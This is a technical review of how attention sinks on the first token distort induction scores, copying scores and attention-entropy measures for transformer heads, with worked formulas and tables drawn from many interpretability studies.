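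*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying attention heads, instead defines the induction score on ordinary text. The score is the head's average attention weight over pairs of tokens from a standard dataset for which literal copying would be correct. It therefore leaves out queries with no repetition to copy and measures heads on the kind of text that models mostly process. But it includes many weak matches, such as a common word that happens to be followed by the same word twice. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that the classic single-token induction pattern accounts for less than 2 per cent of attention on prose.

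The score also misses heads that match on something other than identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found that in Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it matches the vowel sound at the end of the line. It then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Another kind of head matches words across languages. Removing the first token would not correct the scores of these heads, because the score does not count attention to the positions they target.

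Repeated text can also contain several targets for an induction head. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* gave a two-layer model sequences in which A appeared three times, followed by B the first time and C the second. At the third A, the induction head attended to both B and C, with slightly more weight on C when C was close to the end. Its weight on either token is therefore well below 1 even if the first token gets no attention. In ordinary text, a pair of words may have already occurred four times, and a head that divides its attention equally among the four targets can give each at most 0.25.

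Longer tests lower scores as well, because more unrelated tokens share the weight. With 1,000 unrelated tokens instead of 100, the head in the first example gives the target a weight of 0.59, and the target's share of the weight outside the first token falls from 97 to 75 per cent. Correcting for sinks by excluding the first token would not remove this effect, so scores from tests of different lengths would still be hard to compare.

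### When the repeated token comes first

The induction target B can never be the first token of a text, because A comes before it. But the earlier A can be the first token, which causes two further errors.

Attention sinks can inflate the scores of a related type of head, the duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its earlier occurrence. If that occurrence is at the first position, any attention to the sink counts as a correct match. For a head that ignores repetition and always gives the first token a weight of 0.6, this match adds 0.012 to the duplicate-token score when a sequence of 50 random tokens is repeated once without BOS, and 0.12 when the sequence has five tokens. Placing BOS in front moves the sink away from the tokens that repeat.

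The induction mechanism can also fail altogether. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* tested this in a two-layer model from TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models. When the text began with BOS, A and B, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after the next A. When the text began with A instead, the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower.

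A possible reason is that the first-layer head that copies each token into the next position behaves differently at the start of a text. It cannot attend from the second position to the first using positional information alone. The post does not settle on this explanation and also suggests that the model may simply have learned to expect BOS. The test both removes BOS and moves A to the first position, and putting a random token in front of A would help to separate these two changes.

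How much this failure lowers a score depends on the test. If the score averages over 49 queries, one failed match lowers it by at most about 0.02. If each sequence contains a single repeated pair and A is always first, the score can fall to almost zero for a head that works well elsewhere.

### Small models that learn to match and to rest

The heads in the previous examples come from models trained on text, where it is hard to tell why a head rests on the first token. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on a task that needs induction at only one point. Each sequence has 13 tokens: BOS, ten random tokens, a symbol that stands for one of the ten, and the token that came after that one. The model can predict the last token by induction, but it can only guess the random ones.

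Varre and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model predicted the last token correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. For each head in the second layer, they measured the average share of attention that went to BOS at the random positions. They called a head a sink head if this share exceeded 0.9.

Varre and colleagues compared softmax with five other functions for computing attention weights, which they tested with and without normalisation. Sink heads formed with softmax. Functions with positive, normalised weights produced consistently more sink heads than their unnormalised versions. They also produced more sink heads than two functions that allow negative weights did. This fits the account that sinks form because heads have to distribute a fixed total of attention.

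The training objective also affected whether sinks formed. When the loss counted only the final prediction, almost no sinks formed with any type of attention, and most heads duplicated one another. Nothing a head writes at the random positions affects this loss, so training doesn't push the head to write less there. In other runs the loss also included the predictions at the random positions, with a weight of 0.2. The best prediction there gives every token the same probability, so a head that writes varying content would raise the loss. In these runs the heads learned to rest on the first token as well as to match. More sinks formed when the final symbol was the repeated token itself than when it was a different symbol standing for it, and more formed in models without explicit information about position.

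A head could also produce a constant output by spreading its attention evenly, so the need for one does not explain why the attention goes to a single token. Varre and colleagues explain this by how softmax learns. Let $z_i$ be the match score at position $i$, $a_i$ its attention weight, and $u_i$ a measure of how much its value vector helps the prediction. In a simplified model, training changes the match score at a rate

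$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} \propto a_i \left( u_i - \sum_j a_j u_j \right)$$

A position gains attention when its value is more useful than the attention-weighted average, and that value then improves faster because the head uses it more. Under one common loss function, a small initial lead provably grows until the position has all the weight. The proof assumes that every update pushes the output in the same fixed direction, which need not hold in a full transformer.

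The 0.9 threshold applies only where there is nothing to match, so it doesn't show how much weight BOS receives when a match exists. Averaging sink mass over both cases can be misleading. Suppose the head that solves the task gives BOS 0.9 of its attention at each of the ten random positions and 0.1 at the match. Its average over these 11 queries is 0.83, so it would count as a sink head under both the 0.3 and the 0.8 thresholds that researchers have used for large models.

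### Induction forms early, first-token attention later

Sinks also affect how induction scores change during training. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as models suddenly get better at using context. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares when these heads and first-token attention form in three open models, each with about a billion active parameters. The table gives the number of training tokens, in billions, at the earliest saved version of each model that reached the milestone.

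| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10 per cent of heads mainly attend to the first token | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50 per cent of heads mainly attend to the first token | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Half of the heads became first-token heads only after 11 times as much training as induction heads took to appear in OLMo, and 21 times as much in OLMoE. Xu concludes that these are two separate transitions. The evidence that sinks become common later is good, but the evidence that they start later is less clear. OLMoE already had a few sink heads in its earliest saved version, at 20 billion tokens, and Xu's sample includes no version of Pythia between 1 and 6 billion tokens. For OLMo, one passage puts the first sink head at 10 billion tokens, but the tables show none at 52 billion. Each model also comes from a single training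 run.

Unlike the induction score, Xu's measure, selectivity, divides a head's attention to a target by a baseline for other positions. Xu labels each head with the pattern that has the highest selectivity, if that selectivity exceeds 30. In Xu's formula, the baseline is the attention each position would get if attention were spread evenly, so no ratio could exceed about 255 on sequences of 256 tokens. But Xu reports a ratio of 585 for one first-token head, so the baseline is probably the head's measured attention to other positions. If that baseline excludes the first token, a growing sink lowers both the attention to the target and the baseline, and the ratio hardly changes.

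This would explain the history of Pythia 1B's most selective induction head, head 4 in layer 4 (counting from zero). Its induction ratio rose from 4 after 1 billion training tokens to 172 after 6 billion, then fell to 148 and ended at 182. The number of first-token heads in that layer rose from none of the eight at 6 billion tokens to all eight at the end of training, so head 4 was by then also labeled a first-token head.

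A raw induction score could give a very different curve for such a head. If the target keeps 90 per cent of the weight outside the sink while the sink's share grows from 0.1 to 0.6, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.36. On a training plot, the head appears to be losing its ability to match. A sink that forms before induction delays the rise of the curve instead. With 100 unrelated tokens at a match score of 0 and no sink, the target needs a match score of 4.6 to get half of the weight. If the first token is also present with a match score of 7, the target needs 7.1.

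Some falling scores reflect a real loss of function. Xu followed three heads in Pythia 1B that passed the induction test early in training and later became first-token heads. Ablating them soon after they formed lowered the model's accuracy on repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points, while ablating them at the end of training raised it by only 0.3 points. One head in OLMoE changed in the same way. Another OLMoE head lost its induction pattern and became a duplicate-token head, but ablating it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

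A head labelled as a first-token head can still contribute to induction. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, describes a head in Pythia 410M with a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Ablating this head halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. When Xu labelled the 80 heads ranked as most specialised in this model by their strongest pattern, only one was labelled an induction head. Testing all 384 heads directly for induction identified 11, and ablating all 11 reduced accuracy from 3.7 per cent to zero. Only three of the 11 were among the 30 highest-ranked heads, so the ranking may explain part of the difference between the two counts.

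These ablations are noisy because the models rarely solve the test. Pythia 1B's accuracy was about 4 per cent at the end of training, and ablating one randomly chosen set of heads raised it to 36 per cent. Ablating eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8 per cent. The comparison of heads that became sinks with heads that became duplicate-token heads is more convincing within OLMoE, where Xu tested both against random heads from the same layers, but it uses very few heads.

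### Resting as part of what the head does

The raw score arguably contains no error. If the first token takes 72 per cent of the weight on a matched query, the head writes only about a quarter of the target's value vector, and a score of 0.27 describes this correctly. Heads X and Y, with scores of 0.36 and 0.38, would write almost the same amount of the target's content if their value vectors and output matrices were alike. A researcher measuring how strongly a head copies B on a particular kind of input needs the raw weight, with the first token included, perhaps multiplied by the length of the value vector.

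Attention to BOS can even improve the prediction. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs an induction head in which BOS supplies pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that statisticians add to real ones so that a single example does not count as certain evidence. Softmax can add them directly. In the first example, BOS's match score is one point below the target's, so BOS counts as $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, of a match. It takes 27 per cent of the weight it shares with one match, but only 11 per cent when there are three equally good matches. The head therefore writes more strongly when the text provides more evidence. Leaving BOS out when scoring the head would hide this change.

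Varre and colleagues' small models support the same view, since their heads learned to rest on the first token only when doing so lowered the loss. A head that copied at every position would have made worse predictions on the random tokens.

This defence works if the score is meant to measure how much a head copies on the test inputs. But researchers also use the score to decide which heads are induction heads, and there it can be wrong, since it ranks head X below head Y even though X finds the right token far more reliably. Even as a measure of strength, the score applies only to the test inputs, because the same head may put more attention on the first token when the match is a single token than when it is long, or when the type of text changes.

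The sink-excluded score has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for a head that barely attends to the target. A head that gives the first token 99 per cent of its attention and the target 90 per cent of the remainder would score 0.90, although the target receives a weight of only 0.009. This matters because heads can turn into sinks and then have no measurable effect, as Xu found. Reporting the raw score with the sink mass $s$ on the same matched queries avoids choosing between the two scores, since dividing the raw score by $1-s$ gives the target's share of the remaining weight.

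## Copying scores when a head is reading the first token

An induction head must attend to the right token and copy it, but the induction score measures only attention. Some copying scores use only the head's weights, so they don't depend on where the head attends. Others use the head's output on a text, which changes with how much attention the head gives the first token.

### Scores that use only the weights

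Elhage and colleagues turn a head's OV map into a table of effects on the whole vocabulary. They multiply it by the embedding matrix $W_E$, which gives each token its initial vector, and by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts a vector into logits:

$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $u$ is how much the head would add to the logit of token $t$ if it gave all its attention to token $u$. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, so a head that copies should have mostly positive entries there.

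With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is that multiple. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens, such as plural words, raise one another's logits. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

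$$\text{eigenvalue score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The copying score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, and it is close to 0 for a random matrix. Elhage and colleagues judged from the eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy.

The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so a high score means that the head copies on average. Elhage and colleagues warn that some tokens can still lower their own logits. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix

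$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2 and therefore a perfect score, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a more specific test in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands over a drink, and the model has to predict "Mary" as the recipient. Three heads, which they call name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at each name after the model's first layer and applied the head's OV map, as if the head attended only to that name. They converted the result into logits and counted how often the name was among the top five. Over 1,000 samples,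 all three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while an average head scored below 20 per cent.

### Scores that use the head's output

Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens and convert the head's actual output into logits. They subtract the mean logit, set negative values to zero, and calculate the attended token's share of the total increase across the tokens in the sample. They rescale this share to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's, and average the result over ten sequences. The exact formula is uncertain because they give the maximum before rescaling as 0.5, whereas a simple share could reach 1.

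Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, measure copying by moving a head's output from one prompt to another. The clean prompt contains a random sequence, a newline and the same sequence again, and stops just before a token $r$ that the model could predict by induction. In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens replace the first half, so there is nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues run the model on the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output at the last position with its output from the clean prompt. The token-copying score is the average change in the probability of $r$:

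$$\text{token-copying score} = \text{average of } \big[\, P(r \mid \text{corrupted, head patched}) - P(r \mid \text{corrupted}) \,\big]$$

They also define a concept-copying score for heads that copy whole words, using multi-token words in place of random tokens. They patch the head just before the word begins and measure the change in the probability of the word's second token, which the model predicts one step later. Heads that score high on one measure rarely score high on the other.

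### What the first token adds to the output

The BOS token can attend only to itself, so its vector at a given layer is the same in every text. If a head gave BOS all its attention, it would therefore always change the logits in the same way. Let $b(t)$ be this fixed change for token $t$, and let $c_j(t)$ be the change if the head gave all its attention to position $j$ instead. If BOS is the only sink and position $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the remaining weight, the head's effect on the logit of $t$ is

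$$\ell(t) = s\, b(t) + (1-s) \sum_{j \neq \text{BOS}} p_j\, c_j(t)$$

This leaves out the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model computes its logits.

Suppose a head would add 5 to the target's logit if it attended only to the target token. Suppose also that it gives the target 80 per cent of its non-sink weight, and that the other ordinary tokens don't affect the target's logit. With a sink mass of 0.9 and no contribution from BOS, the head adds only $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 5 = 0.4$. The table gives the results for other sink masses, and for a BOS token that would lower the target's logit by 0.5 if it received all the attention.

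| Sink mass | Weight on target | Logit added if $b = 0$ | Logit added if $b = -0.5$ | Most-attended token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Target |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Target |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.75 | BOS |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.4 | −0.05 | BOS |

At a sink mass of 0.9, the head seems to suppress the target slightly, although its OV map copies the target strongly. At full attention, BOS would have only a tenth of the target's effect, but it gets 11 times the target's attention weight. When the sink mass is high, the first token can therefore still affect the score even if its value vector is short.

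A ratio such as Olsson and colleagues' score responds differently. If BOS contributes nothing, the sink shrinks the numerator and denominator equally and the score stays the same. But suppose that, at full attention, BOS would raise the logits of 12 of the other 24 tokens in a sample by 0.2 each and lower the rest by 0.2 each. With a sink mass of 0.9, the target's logit rises by 0.4 and those of the 12 tokens rise by 2.16 in total. The target's share of the increase is then 16 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without the sink.

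Comparing two logits removes much of this error. Wang and colleagues measure how much a head favours the correct name over the other name in the sentence. They assign names to the two roles at random, so any fixed preference for "Mary" over "John" averages out over many sentences. But the difference is still proportional to $1-s$.

Patching also makes the fixed term less important. If the head gives BOS all its attention in the corrupted prompt, replacing its output changes the logit of $t$ directly by

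$$\Delta \ell(t) = (1-s)\left[\sum_{j \neq \text{BOS}} p_j\, c_j(t) - b(t)\right]$$

The fixed effect of BOS now has a weight of $1-s$ instead of $s$. In the last row of the table, patching would raise the target's logit by 0.45, while the head's own output lowers it by 0.05. In practice, the head may also attend to the newline between the two sequences, which can also be a sink.

The causal score can exaggerate the remaining dilution because it measures probabilities. A random token has a very low probability in the corrupted prompt, and adding $\Delta\ell$ to its logit multiplies that probability by about $e^{\Delta\ell}$. If $b$ is zero, increasing the sink mass from 0 to 0.9 reduces the head's effect on the logit by a factor of 10, from 4 to 0.4, but reduces the increase in probability by a factor of about 109. This calculation ignores the later layers, which can strengthen or weaken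 the effect.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a test that removes the first token's contribution. The test replaces only the value vector at the earlier occurrence of a name and checks whether the head's contribution follows the new name. The attention weight on BOS and the BOS value vector stay the same, so the BOS contribution cancels in the difference between the two outputs. The size of that difference still depends on how much attention the head gives to the name. One head in the study has an output-based copying score of 0.674, but the paper treats such scores as descriptive and bases its claim that heads copy on interventions.

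### When the most-attended token is BOS

A copying test also has to specify which token the head should be copying. Olsson and colleagues refer to the token the head attends to, but do not explain how to choose it when a head divides its attention. An obvious choice is the token with the largest weight, but that token is BOS whenever

$$s > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the target's share of the non-sink weight and no other token has more weight than the target. For the head in the table, this happens once the sink mass exceeds 0.44. With a sink mass of 0.5, the head adds 2 to the target's logit, but the test checks whether it promotes BOS. The head will almost certainly fail, because BOS appears only at the start of a text and is never a correct prediction later on.

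The same problem arises when a head copies on some queries and attends to BOS on others. A head that copies perfectly on 30 per cent of queries and attends to BOS on the rest would pass the copying test on 30 per cent of queries. A head that always attends to ordinary tokens but promotes the attended token only 30 per cent of the time would get the same result.

Olsson and colleagues' copying test is especially vulnerable to this confound for induction heads. They define copying on a repeated sequence, but the test uses its 25 random tokens only once, so an induction head usually has no earlier match to attend to. They left out the start token by mistake and say that including it would have been better. But with a start token, an induction head would probably have put most of its attention there, and the test would have measured whether the head copies the start token.

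Leaving out the BOS token may have helped by accident. When Barbero and colleagues removed the usual BOS token from the input to one of the small models they had trained, its sinks almost disappeared. If the same happened in the models that Olsson and colleagues scored, the heads would have attended to ordinary tokens, which they could copy. This might partly explain why their copying score agrees well with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models. The agreement may not hold in larger models. Xu found that heads that mainly attend to the first token are widespread in models with at least about 100 million parameters, although none are in the first two layers.

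GPT-2 small has a head that would fail such a test despite being useful. When a name appears for the second time, head 5.8 (layer 5, head 8, counting from zero) attends most to the start token. Its next-largest weight, below 0.1, is on the token after the name's first occurrence. Wang and colleagues found that this head helps the model choose the right name, probably by strengthening a signal about the position of the repeated name. Its contribution goes through later heads, so even a correct test of direct copying might miss it.

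Excluding BOS before choosing the token is a simple remedy. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues did this in *Copy Suppression* (2023), in one of their tests of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This head does the opposite of copying: when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, it attends to that token and lowers its logit. They took the 5 per cent of predictions where the head was most useful and selected the two most-attended tokens other than BOS. These tokens received an average weight of 0.21 each, so more than half of the head's attention went elsewhere.

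If BOS is excluded on queries where the head attends mostly to BOS, the next most-attended token may have a weight of only 0.01, and whether its logit rises then depends mostly on $b(t)$. Requiring a minimum attention weight avoids this. In another test, McDougall and colleagues counted only pairs of tokens with an attention weight above 10 per cent. In 78.24 per cent of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most.

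### What the weights leave out

The weights alone give a similar figure for head 10.7. When McDougall and colleagues simulated full attention to each token in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most in 84.70 per cent of cases. The two figures are close enough to show that the OV map is a good guide to what this head does when it attends to a token. Some of the gap may come from the sink, because the 10 per cent filter does not exclude BOS, and GPT-2's end-of-text marker, often used as its BOS token, is one of the tokens that the head suppresses least.

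Both figures leave out how often the head attends to such tokens. Weight-based scores are immune to sinks because $s$ does not appear in $M$, and BOS supplies only one of the roughly 50,000 columns of $M$. But for the same reason, a head with a sink mass of 0.99 gets the same score as an otherwise identical head with no sink, so it can count as a copier even if it almost never attends to anything it could copy.

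This happens with backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. McDougall and colleagues found that these backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Ablating the name movers does not change the backup heads' weights, so any score based on those weights stays the same, even though the backup heads' contribution grows from slight to substantial.

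Averaging over the vocabulary also weights rare and common tokens equally. The tokens that head 10.7 fails to suppress include many function words, such as "of" and "the". These words make up a much larger share of most texts than of the vocabulary, so the head's success rate on text can differ from its rate over the vocabulary even without a sink.

Weights can also predict attention patterns, with a similar limitation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measures how strongly a head's weights interact with the model's encoding of position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, this measure's rank correlation with the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had low values, but so did many other heads. The paper concludes that a low value is necessary but not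 sufficient for induction, because induction also requires other heads. Sinks may account for some of the heads with low values that don't score well on induction, since a head that could perform induction but attends mostly to the first token would have a low value and a low induction score.

Attention to BOS during a copying task helps identify heads that are not copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for the heads that Pythia models consistently use for copying across different inputs. The odds of belonging to this shared core were 62 to 90 per cent lower for heads that attend to BOS than for other heads. But the odds were not zero, so attention to BOS alone does not rule out a role in copying.

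Wang and colleagues combined evidence from weights and attention. They showed that the name movers can copy names and that they give the correct name an average weight of 0.59. They also plotted the weight $a$ on a name against the head's effect on that name's logit, and found correlations above 0.81. If the rest of the attention goes to BOS, the formula above predicts a straight line:

$$\ell = b + a\,(c - b)$$

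Here $c$ is the head's effect when all its attention is on the name. The slope measures how much more attention to the name raises the name's logit than attention to BOS does, and it does not depend on the average sink mass. A slope fitted to real text would give a copying score that avoids the dilution, provided the head's attention varies enough and the other tokens contribute little. The slope should be reported with the average attention weight on the name, because a head that rarely attends to names could have the same slope as a name mover.

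### How well attention predicts causal copying

Across the heads of Llama 2 7B, Feucht and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between their token-copying score and attention to the token that induction would copy. They also found significant correlations in Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. For concept copying in Llama 2 7B, the correlation with attention to the last token of the word was 0.44.

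The result supports the assumption behind the induction score, that heads which attend to the next token of a repeated sequence tend to raise its probability. But a correlation of 0.63 means that a linear fit to the attention scores explains only about 40 per cent of the variation in causal scores, and Feucht and colleagues describe their scatterplots as quite noisy. Most heads in a large model probably have low values on both measures, so a few strong copiers could produce much of the correlation. The correlation does not validate any particular cutoff or the order of heads with similar scores.

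It also does not validate the raw induction score, because Feucht and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vectors to reduce the effect of resting positions. They do not report a correlation for raw attention, so we cannot tell whether the weighting helped. It may even cause some of the disagreement. Suppose the head in the table has a sink mass of 0.9 and the value vector of BOS is 5 per cent as long as those of the other tokens. The target then has 55 per cent of the value-weighted attention, although the head adds only a tenth as much to the target's logit as it would without the sink. This happens because the attention score measures where the head's output comes from, while the causal score also depends on the size of that output.

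Ablation gives more direct support for the causal score. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B with their averages, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens but could still translate words. In Pythia 6.9B, the same ablation also damaged translation, so the score separates verbatim copying from other tasks less clearly in that model.

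## Entropy of attention in Llama models, with and without the first token

Unlike induction and copying scores, attention entropy doesn't need a target token, so researchers can calculate it for any head on any text. Low entropy means that a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens, which researchers usually take as a sign that it selects relevant ones. A head that puts 95 per cent of its weight on the first token also has low entropy, though it may not be selecting relevant tokens. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that low entropy neither identifies the attended content nor implies better performance.

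### Splitting entropy into two parts

Suppose a query gives one sink a weight of $s$ and gives every other position $j$ a weight of $(1-s)\,p_j$, where the shares $p_j$ sum to 1. Its entropy is then

$$H = -s \log s - \sum_j (1-s)\,p_j \log\big[(1-s)\,p_j\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the second term splits in two:

$$H = \underbrace{-s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)}_{h(s)} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad H_{\text{rest}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

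The first part, $h(s)$, is the entropy of a two-way choice between the sink and everything else, which is at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The second part is $1-s$ times the entropy of the remaining weights, after they are rescaled to sum to 1. If there are several sinks, the identity needs a third term, $s$ times the entropy of the weights among the sinks, rescaled in the same way.

Three very different heads can have almost the same total entropy:

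| Head | Sink mass | Entropy of the rest | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 50 tokens | 0.9 | 3.91 | 0.72 |
| Divides its attention equally between two ordinary tokens | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Divides its attention equally between the first token and one target | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first head attends equally to all the ordinary tokens, while the third attends to only one of them. The sink raises the third head's entropy, which would be zero without it. A sink lowers total entropy only if $H_{\text{rest}}$ is greater than $h(s)/s$, which is 0.87 at a sink mass of 0.7.

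### Measurements in three Llama models

*Contribution Weights* reports the average entropy of attention weights and of value-weighted attention in three Llama models, with and without the first token. It uses text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

| Model | Attention, all tokens | Attention, first token excluded | Value-weighted, all tokens | Value-weighted, first token excluded |
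|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.40 | 2.42 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3B | 1.21 | 2.54 | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| Llama 8B | 1.21 | 2.61 | 2.30 | 2.58 |

An entropy of $H$ corresponds to an even spread over $e^H$ tokens. By this measure, the 8B model attends to about 3 tokens when the first token is included and about 14 when it is excluded. Including the first token also makes the 8B model seem more focused than the 1B model, even though the 8B model spreads its attention more widely over the other tokens.

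Value weighting removes most of the first token's effect. In the 8B model, the first token receives 71 per cent of the attention weight on average but only 16 per cent of the value-weighted attention. Value weighting therefore raises the entropy from 1.21 to 2.30, and excluding the first token as well adds only 0.28. Among the other tokens, value weighting lowers the entropy only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.58. The paper's own metric, which also takes the direction of the value vectors into account, lowers it to 2.27.

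### Why the identity fails for averages

The identity holds for each query, but the figures in the table are averages over queries, heads and layers. For the 8B model, the average first-token weight is 0.708. Putting this and the average of 2.61 into the identity gives

$$h(0.708) + 0.292 \times 2.61 = 0.60 + 0.76 \approx 1.37$$

which is higher than the measured 1.21. For the 1B model, whose average first-token weight is 0.632, the same calculation gives 1.55 instead of 1.40. The 3B model is a less useful check because its reported first-token figures are identical to those of the 8B model, which may be a copying error.

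One reason for the gap is that $h(s)$ is concave, so its value at the average sink mass is at least as high as its average over the queries. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the first token for half of the queries and 40 per cent for the other half. Its average sink mass is 0.7, and $h(0.7)$ is 0.61, but the average of $h(s)$ is 0.34.

The other reason is that the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. If the queries with the most weight on the first token also spread the rest of their attention most widely, the average of $(1-s)H_{\text{rest}}$ is lower than the product of averages used in the calculation. The published averages do not show how much each effect contributes.

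Because entropy is concave, averaging attention patterns before calculating entropy causes a similar error. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, points out that averaging first systematically overestimates entropy. For example, if two heads each attend to a single but different token, each has zero entropy, but the average of their patterns has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

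### Specialised or inactive

Researchers who use entropy to label heads disagree about what a low value means. In *RADAR* (2025), Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues treat it as a sign of specialisation. Their method tries to detect whether a language model is recalling an answer or working it out. One of its 37 features is the number of "specialised" heads, defined as those with an entropy below 1.5. The formula does not exclude the first token, so heads that attend mostly to that token can also count as specialised.

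The fixed threshold causes a second problem, because entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of available tokens. One of the recall prompts, "The capital of France is", has five tokens. Even if every query spread its attention evenly, the average entropy would be only 0.96. If the feature averages over queries, every head therefore counts as specialised on this prompt. For an 11-token reasoning prompt from the same training set, the maximum average is 1.59. The number of specialised heads may partly reflect prompt length.

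Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, also favour low-entropy heads when they decide which heads to remove from a model to make it smaller. Their score combines a head's importance $I$, estimated from the gradient of the loss, with its entropy $E$. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)(1-E)$$

The method prunes the heads with the lowest scores first. In BERT, Choi and colleagues found that pruning by importance alone removed some heads that attended to words expressing sentiment, and the entropy term helps to keep such heads. But they compute entropy over all input tokens, including CLS and SEP, so the term can also protect a head that attends mostly to SEP. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a nearly idle head with an importance of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.1 scores 0.48, while a more useful head with an importance of 0.5 and an entropy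 of 0.7 scores 0.40, so the method would remove the more useful head first.

Choi and colleagues also derive a bound on how much pruning can harm the model on new data, and removing low-entropy heads makes this bound worse. But the bound uses the length of the longest value vector in any head, so attention to SEP counts the same as attention to a word with a long value vector. The combined score still improved model quality by up to 15.2 per cent over importance alone. They tuned $\alpha$ for each task and level of compression, which may have limited the harm from sinks.

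Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, use low entropy in the opposite sense. One of the twelve scores they compare marks a head as potentially inactive if its average entropy falls below a threshold. They include this score because a head may concentrate its attention on several tokens. For example, a head that splits its attention equally between two sinks gives the first token a weight of only 0.5, but its entropy is still low, at 0.69. In their examples, OLMo 2 7B uses two sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token instead of the first.

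This score has the opposite weakness to the one in *RADAR*. A head that always attends to the previous token has near-zero entropy and would count as inactive, although induction depends on such heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues calculate entropy over all positions, so the score does not distinguish this head from one that always attends to the first token. They decided against treating very high entropy as another sign of inactivity, because heads in early layers often spread their attention widely and those layers tend to be important.

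That objection also applies to the conclusion of Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, that high-entropy heads are critical for reasoning. In Qwen3-0.6B, they found four heads with consistently high entropy and three with consistently low entropy across 11 tasks. The low-entropy heads mostly behaved as sinks. The researchers then disabled each group and, for comparison, four sets of randomly chosen heads.

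| Test | Original score | High-entropy heads disabled | Low-entropy heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 to 25.0 |
| GSM8K | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 to 37.0 |
| MMLU | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |

The high-entropy heads clearly matter, but three of the four are in the first layer, while all the random sets combined include only one first-layer head. Chen and colleagues describe the random sets as matched by layer, but the listed heads do not support this. One random set also includes one of the high-entropy heads. The large drop may therefore come from damage to the first layer, regardless of its heads' entropy. The low-entropy heads mattered about as much as random ones, which is weak evidence that they are idle.

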